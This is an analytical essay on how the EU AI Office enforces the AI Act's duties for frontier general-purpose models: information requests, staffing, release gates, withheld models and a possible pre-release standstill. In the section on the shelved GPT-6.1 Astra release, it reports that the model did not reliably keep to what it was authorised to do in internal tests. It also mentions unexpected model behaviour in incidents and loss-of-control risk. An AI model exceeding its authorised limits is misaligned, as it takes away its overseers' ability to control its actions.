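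A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, since an implementing regulation can't give the Commission a power that the Act doesn't. The legislators authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and Article 101 doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that it can already restrict a model under Article 93 and that the regulation only provides a faster procedure. This reply works well for a model already on the market, but for an unreleased model it depends on the disputed claim that Article 93 applies before release.

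### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, who is probably the best source because his firm acts for providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the date, but it confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, TIC's en la Web, 2026).

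Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. They fall into two groups:

| | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 10 companies with the most advanced models | About 20 companies |
| Subjects | Security, independent external evaluation, monitoring after release | Copyright compliance, summaries of training data |
| Reason for choosing them | The capability of their models | No published summary, no part in informal talks with the AI Office |

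Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the figures of 10 and 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but this seems to be the total for both groups. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received requests. Virkkunen also mentioned companies from China.

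The questions about safety closely follow the duties of systemic-risk providers. Mätzler confirms that these providers received additional questions on Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations, because the models had become so hard to assess. The guidance is useful because the Code gives companies considerable freedom in choosing evaluators and running tests. In Dublin in October, Virkkunen complained that companies don't invest enough time and resources in testing their models.

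By September, the Commission's tone had become harsher. Its spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Sources also disagree on when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its further questions about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg gives October, but ECO reported that Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon they had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. Among other things, the office asked which models had behaved unexpectedly. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

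The formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects would be the first step towards a possible fine, but the Commission could still close the case without one. By early December, it hadn't announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

The implementing regulation provides for interim measures only "before" the Commission opens proceedings. If another serious incident happened afterwards, the Commission would presumably have to rely on Article 93, with its normal right to be heard, or open a separate case.

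### Staff, experts and whistleblowers

The AI Office has few people for this work. AFP later put the Office's staff at around 125, fewer than the Commission counted in July. Even if all 38 people in AI safety worked only on the ten or so companies in the safety group, there would be about four people per company to read every Framework, Model Report and incident report and run the evaluations.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur, considers current staffing far too low. He also wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office's operational independence and political backing.

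The scientific panel could ease some of the pressure by providing evaluators. But its members are outside advisers, so the office can't count on 60 extra full-time testers, and those with recent ties to a developer may be unsuitable for some evaluations. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes Abate's work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems as central to the office's mandate.

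Getting access to a model can be as hard as finding people to test it. The EU waited a long time before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official conceded to AFP that this might happen again with another model. Etailment reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. These would let the Commission run sensitive tests without relying on a company's computers, but the company would still have to supply the model.

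The Commission also launched a confidential whistleblower tool at the start of enforcement. For enforcing the duties before release, it may be more useful than several extra inspectors. An engineer who works on a closed model knows its training compute and whether the company already uses it internally, which outsiders can rarely find out. A tip would also give the Commission something specific to ask about in an Article 91 request. The Commission hasn't reported any results, so how well the tool works is still unknown.

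Mondaq expects complaints from downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model, to become another important source of information. Article 89(2) gives these providers a right to complain. They will notice poor documentation or a sudden change in a model's behaviour, but usually only once they have access to the model.

### How firmly to enforce

In July 2026, researchers and civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, published an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen. According to Soares, the signatories urged them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on the Commission being willing to impose penalties where appropriate.

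SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. This is plausible because companies are deciding now how much detail to put in a Model Report and how early to look for external evaluators. If the AI Office accepts a thin report from one, the others will soon learn that they can submit thin reports too. Touzet also wanted regulators not to wait for a major incident, which makes particular sense for models that people can download.

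The Commission told Soares that it intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Act partly supports this, since Articles 91, 92 and 93 each allow a structured dialogue before the Commission acts. Dialogue is also faster than a formal procedure, and a small office depends on companies to explain systems it couldn't easily understand by itself. A company that expects every admission to lead to a fine may tell the office less.

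The Commission also has a political reason for caution. After it announced a fine of EUR 890 million against Google under another law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the leading developers are American, so the first large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction.

Dialogue only works if companies expect tougher measures if it fails. The AI Office wasn't satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, so formal requests were a reasonable next step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted in late November that civil-society groups were still calling on EU leaders to support full enforcement.

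The Commission can enforce the Act firmly without starting with a large fine. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be legally difficult because of the dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Losing in court could weaken the Commission's position on unreleased models for years. A much safer first case would be against a provider that ignored an information request or never notified the Commission of a released model. The Commission could also evaluate a leading model already on the EU market, where the dispute about testing doesn't arise, to check whether the provider's Model Report is accurate.

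## Whether the duties can hold back a release

A release gate is a rule under which a company may not release a model until it has met a stated condition. Four tests help to decide whether the duties for systemic-risk models amount to one:

1. The company must file something with the regulator before release.
2. A standstill period follows, meaning a fixed time in which the regulator can object.
3. Someone other than the company decides whether the release goes ahead.
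4. Releasing the model without clearance is unlawful.

EU merger control passes all four tests. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. Clearance normally takes up to 25 working days in a simple case.

### Applying the tests

The first five rows of the table cover systemic-risk models. The last two cover high-risk AI systems, which have a separate procedure under Article 43 of the Act.

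| Duty | Filing before release | Standstill | Outside decision | Unlawful without clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Usually | No | No | No |
| Framework deadline (Measure 1.1) | Usually, for a company's first systemic-risk model | Two weeks, but nobody can object | No | No |
| Decision to proceed (Measure 4.2) | No | No | No, the company decides | Only the Code forbids it |
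| Model Report (Measure 7.7) | No, due by release day or up to 15 business days later | No | No | No |
| Commission measures (Article 93) | No | No | Yes, if the Commission acts | Only after the Commission has acted |
| High-risk system checked by an outside body (Article 43) | Yes | No fixed period, the provider waits for a certificate | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk system checked by its own provider (Article 43) | Not for approval | No | No, the provider decides | Yes, if the provider hasn't done the check |

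Providers usually have to notify long before release, but the deadline can fall after it. If extra training pushes a model over the compute threshold on 1 June and the company launches it on 5 June, the company must notify by 15 June at the latest. A provider that misses the deadline infringes Article 52, but that doesn't make the release itself unlawful under the Act.

Of these duties, the Framework deadline looks most like a standstill, but the AI Office may receive the Framework only a week before release and has no right to object. The deadline also matters much less after the first model, because a company that already has an approved Framework can release its next model without filing a new one.

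Measure 4.2 contains the only outright ban on proceeding, but the company itself decides whether the ban applies. Under Article 93 the Commission decides, but the model can stay on the market until the Commission acts. Neither provision requires a company to get the Commission's approval before launching a model.

### The comparison with high-risk AI systems

The Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before release, but not general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that these assessments follow the model of EU product safety law, and that lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations.

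A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Who does the check depends on the product. The first paragraph of Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) covers biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. A provider that has applied the EU's harmonised standards can either check the system itself or use a notified body, an independent organisation that tests and certifies products. If there are no such standards, it must use a notified body. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the provider follows those laws, which often require a notified body too.

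Most other high-risk uses, including credit scoring and grading students, need only "internal control". For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants examines its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration that the software complies, and adds the CE mark. It doesn't need anyone else to review the software before selling it.

Internal control therefore resembles Measure 4.2, since the company judges its own product in both cases. But the Act itself forbids a provider from selling the ranking software before completing the assessment, whereas Measure 4.2 binds only companies that have signed the Code, and they can leave it. The Act is thus formally stricter about releasing a program that sorts CVs than about releasing a model that may be able to attack a power grid.

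The AI Office will handle third-party assessments for AI systems under its supervision. It will therefore be able to withhold a certificate from a company's biometric product, but not from the model inside it. This power is untested because the high-risk rules won't apply before December 2027.

Extending the notified-body procedure to frontier models would be difficult. A notified body checks a product against written requirements. For a frontier model, someone would first have to decide how much risk of a cyberattack or a loss of control is acceptable, and the Code leaves that decision to each company.

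### The case that the duties are a gate

The argument that the duties can hold back a release starts with Article 55, which binds every provider of a systemic-risk model whether or not it has signed anything. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The provider must therefore start mitigating the risks of a release before the release. If no safeguard reduces a risk enough, the only mitigation left is to keep the model off the market.

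Measure 4.2 expressly commits signatories not to launch a model whose risks they have found unacceptable. Few legal departments would allow a company to break that public commitment, especially since its own records would give the Commission good evidence of an infringement of Article 55, for which the Commission can fine the company.

CSET comes closest to reading the duties as a condition for release. It describes a process that companies must repeat until every risk is acceptable, and says that only then are they "supposed to progress with the release". But CSET also points out that the companies decide for themselves what is acceptable, so it supports this reading only in part. Stan reported that the EU can "block market access", but this refers to the Commission's enforcement powers, not to a condition that every model has to meet.

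Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks, but it doesn't say how far they must reduce them, and it doesn't forbid a release if some risk remains. The requirement that risks be "acceptable" comes from the Code. A non-signatory such as Meta could say that it had assessed the risks and reduced them substantially before releasing the model. The Commission would then have to argue that "mitigate" implies a maximum level of remaining risk.

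### The case that they are only a reporting duty

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that Europe "has no pre-release check". There is good evidence for this, since the Code's drafters deliberately avoided requiring approval and the AI Office doesn't have to read the Model Report.

Suppose a company sends its report at 9 a.m. and releases the model to customers at noon. At 11, an expert at the AI Office notices that the company counted crashed test runs as failed attacks, so the model is more dangerous than reported. She can ask the company to wait, but it can refuse and launch as planned. If the company had sent only an interim report, she probably wouldn't have noticed the mistake until weeks later.

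Constantin seems to argue the opposite in an article published nine days later, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for third-party evaluators and for permission under competition law to coordinate on safety. Constantin replied that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025. The two articles are compatible, because a company can have a legal duty to test its model even though no authority checks the results before launch.

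She slightly overstates the Act's requirements on evaluators, though. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but the requirement to use independent outside evaluators is in the Code. Virkkunen made the same simplification in Lisbon. According to ECO, she called testing by external experts an obligation under the AI Act.

Most of the work the duties require goes beyond informing the regulator. Even when a company's report is delayed, the Code doesn't allow it to put off its risk assessment until after the launch.

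### The case that companies operate the gate themselves

On this view, the duties can hold back a release, but the company sets the conditions, decides when they require a delay, and answers to the Commission later. This view fits the texts best, because a signatory sets and applies its own risk tiers and the Commission mostly checks its work afterwards.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Act's approach as industry self-governance through standards and codes of practice. They worry that companies have so much discretion that the rules could do little to constrain AI agents. They also argue that occasional checks by a regulator don't suit systems that act continuously.

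In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly objects that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms are still partly up to the companies, and that one company's definitions are hard to compare with another's. She adds that safety work involves decisions, such as what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that companies don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies how to choose.

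She overstates the problem for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and describe in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead. But the report has no entry for why they stopped testing when they did, which matters because dangerous abilities sometimes appear only after long effort. The public sees even less than the AI Office, so her proposal would help outside researchers more.

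The Commission's conduct also fits this view. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Virkkunen said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control and that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. The Commission is trying to influence how companies run their release gates through its guidance on evaluations, but it has not asked to run the gates itself.

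A pre-release check of this kind works only if the company is willing to hold back a model when a lot of money depends on the launch. One way to judge that willingness is to look at which models companies have held back, and why.

### Models delayed or withheld since August 2025

The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 and uses public sources to find the most likely reason for each delay.

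Companies made 11% of releases available in the EU later than in the US or not at all, and 7% in the UK. These shares equal about 41 and 26 releases, close to the study's total of 68 cases, so the total presumably counts a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a lack of computing power or missing language support. Meta held back the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU.

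*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports on a study that found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model release. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies studied didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU.

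This is weaker evidence about the AI Act than it looks. The model rules applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, as the researchers point out. A more basic limitation is that the study measures delays relative to the US. If Measure 4.2 led a company to postpone a model everywhere, the study would record no delay. It therefore can't show whether EU duties make companies more careful, only whether companies avoid the EU.

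The cases in which companies held a model back have to be examined one by one:

| Model or product | What the company did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gave access only to selected partners | Misuse by criminals, and time for defenders to prepare |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | Later pulled both | US export controls |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed it, then released it first to selected organisations | Stronger security and cyber risk |
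| Siri AI | Withheld it in the EU | The EU's Digital Markets Act |

According to Mondaq, Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give the people who defend computer systems time to adapt. These reasons would apply in any country. The Code also lists such limits on access, but Anthropic didn't mention an EU duty.

The restrictions that kept criminals from using Mythos also kept out European regulators. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access. A spokesman avoided the question of whether it had formally asked. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only public authority that had tested the model directly. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's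 most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access.

The export controls were also unrelated to the AI Act. The Centre's researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its security, monitoring and control measures, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. UNN's *OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's internal evaluation had put the model at the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, so corporate customers in a trusted-access programme received it first. That level comes from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI's framework for the EU's Code draws on. One decision can therefore satisfy both frameworks, and an outsider can't tell which one influenced the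 release.

Apple blamed EU regulation for the delay of Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant, but the European Commission disputed this. Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its duty under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, to make its products work with those of competitors. After the Commission refused, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. A company in a dispute with a regulator has an obvious reason to blame the law, so its explanation isn't conclusive.

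None of these cases documents a company delaying, restricting or withholding a model because of the duties for systemic-risk models. They show that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety reasons, which is necessary if companies are to decide for themselves whether a model can be released. Two companies did so in 2026, when their models' cyberattack capabilities were drawing intense public attention. It is harder to know whether a company would do the same for a less visible risk, such as manipulation.

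### The release that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The reported reason for this decision is a safety test, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly linked the decision to the AI Act or the Code.

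The Code may still have required the same decision. A model that exceeds its authority raises the risk of a loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. If the test results failed the criteria in OpenAI's Framework, Measure 4.2 required the company not to release the model. But after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had other reasons for caution, including lawsuits, angry customers and attention from American politicians. It might well have made the same decision without an EU AI law.

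The AI Office is better placed than the public to find out whether anyone at OpenAI cited the Framework, because it can ask a signatory for its records of key decisions about risk. OpenAI might object that the Act doesn't cover a model it never released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they keep in-house may still fall under the Act.

Shelving the release doesn't end the company's obligations under the Code, because Measure 4.2 also covers internal use. If OpenAI's engineers kept working with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company also had to judge the risks of that use acceptable. A model that doesn't stay within its limits may be more dangerous inside the company's own network than in a customer's browser.

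### What a standstill could achieve

Under a standstill, a company would send its Model Report a set period before launch and could release the model when that period ended, unless the regulator objected. Prior approval would be stricter, because the company would have to wait until the regulator approved the release, however long that took. Either rule would bind companies that haven't signed the Code only if the Act were amended.

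A standstill would mainly give the regulator time to catch errors. In the example of the crashed test runs, the expert needs more samples from the company, a few days to study them and perhaps a new test. Two weeks might be enough. Starting these checks on launch day is too late for a model that anyone can download, but much less of a problem for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can restrict it within hours.

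A delay can also help people outside the regulator. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, thinks Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos could become a useful norm of giving defenders dangerous capabilities before attackers get them. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which would be the time available to prepare. But CEPS points out that early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, so the delay helps only if smaller defenders can use the time too. For a standstill to achieve this, the Commission would have to share what it learned, for example with ENISA, and hospitals and utilities would have to act on it.

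The biggest weakness of an EU standstill is that it delays release only in the EU. If a company launches a model in the US on 1 June and in the EU on 1 July, a criminal outside the EU can use it in June to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's own security team can't yet use it to look for flaws. For cyberattacks, a standstill could therefore make Europeans slightly less safe during the waiting period. It would reduce the risk only if companies held back their models worldwide.

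Some of the duties might hold back a release. CSET considers companies unlikely to train different models for different jurisdictions just to avoid the AI Act, because training costs too much. Choosing a different launch date is much easier. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days after the US, although developers in both places could use it through the API from the same day. A company that expected a standstill to cause problems could leave the EU out of the first launch and, in the worst case, never release the model there.

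The AI Office's capacity is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Suppose ten companies each release three systemic-risk models a year. If each of the 30 reports is under review for 30 days, the office has an average of 30 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2.5 reports under review at any one time, which its AI safety staff could probably manage. However, leading developers often launch within days of one another. If five reports arrived in one week, a standstill might end before anyone had read the last two properly, leaving the public exposed to any risks the staff had missed. Under prior approval, the staff shortage would affect the companies instead, since all five might have to wait.

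Prior approval would also give officials a reason to delay. An official who approves a model shares the blame if it causes harm, but gets little credit if it is useful and arrives on time. Without an agreed limit on acceptable risk, the official's safest choice is to keep asking questions. This is a good reason not to introduce prior approval until the Commission and the companies have at least made their risk tiers comparable.

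A regulator can also examine models early without having the power to delay them. AI Central reported that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, under agreements with the developers. Constantin notes that the American review is voluntary and explicitly not a clearance. It seems to have given US officials earlier access to Mythos than the EU had. But it depends on the companies' goodwill, and the EU can count on less of it because the leading developers are American.

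Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Such a team could notice a faulty test while it was running, rather than later in a finished report. She considers access necessary but not enough, because the teams would still judge companies by the companies' own definitions.

### Thirty days out of seven weeks

The cost of a standstill depends on how long a model stays ahead of its competitors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put the median lead at about seven weeks in 2026, or 49 days. If a company launches in the US at once but has to wait in the EU, the arithmetic is simple:

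| Waiting period | Share of a 49-day lead | Days left at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 35 |
| 15 business days (21 days) | 43% | 28 |
| 30 days | 61% | 19 |

With a 30-day standstill, people in the EU would miss well over half of the time the model was the best in the world. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus was three weeks longer than the median lead.

A model with a lead shorter than the median could be overtaken before it reached the EU. With a lead of 25 days, for example, it would arrive five days after a better model had launched in the US.

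The delay could be shorter if the company prepared early. If it normally finished its Model Report ten days before the launch, a 30-day standstill would delay the launch by only 20 days, or 41% of the lead. However, companies often adjust a model until shortly before release, so lawmakers would have to specify which changes restart the standstill. A strict rule would discourage companies from fixing late problems, while a loose one would let them change a model after reporting on it.

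The company itself loses less than the 61% figure suggests if every competitor also has to wait 30 days, because the order of EU launches stays the same. Its model arrives on day 30 and the model that overtakes it arrives on day 79, so the company still leads the European market for 49 days. The delay mostly hurts European customers, who get every new model a month late. That hardly matters to someone who drafts letters with a chatbot, but it would matter much more to a bank whose attackers already have the newer model.

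### A shorter and narrower standstill

A general 30-day standstill therefore doesn't seem worth the delay, at least while the US has no standstill of its own. The case is much stronger for models whose parameters a company plans to publish, because a mistaken release can't be reversed and a 14-day wait would use up at most 29% of a typical lead. The company would deliver the full Model Report at the start of the period, and the AI Office could use the time to request samples and prepare an urgent measure if it found an apparent infringement.

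The waiting period could also apply whenever a model reaches a risk tier that none of the company's earlier models had reached. This would cover dangerous models kept on the company's own servers too. But companies define their own tiers, so one could avoid the wait by making its tiers very wide. Publishing a model's parameters is a much clearer trigger, because everyone can see whether a company has done it.

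The signatories could accept early delivery in a revised Code without waiting for new legislation. They would probably resist, as providers did during the drafting. Meta, which has published the parameters of some of its largest models, hasn't signed the Code, so a voluntary rule wouldn't cover one of the companies whose releases it would be most useful to delay.
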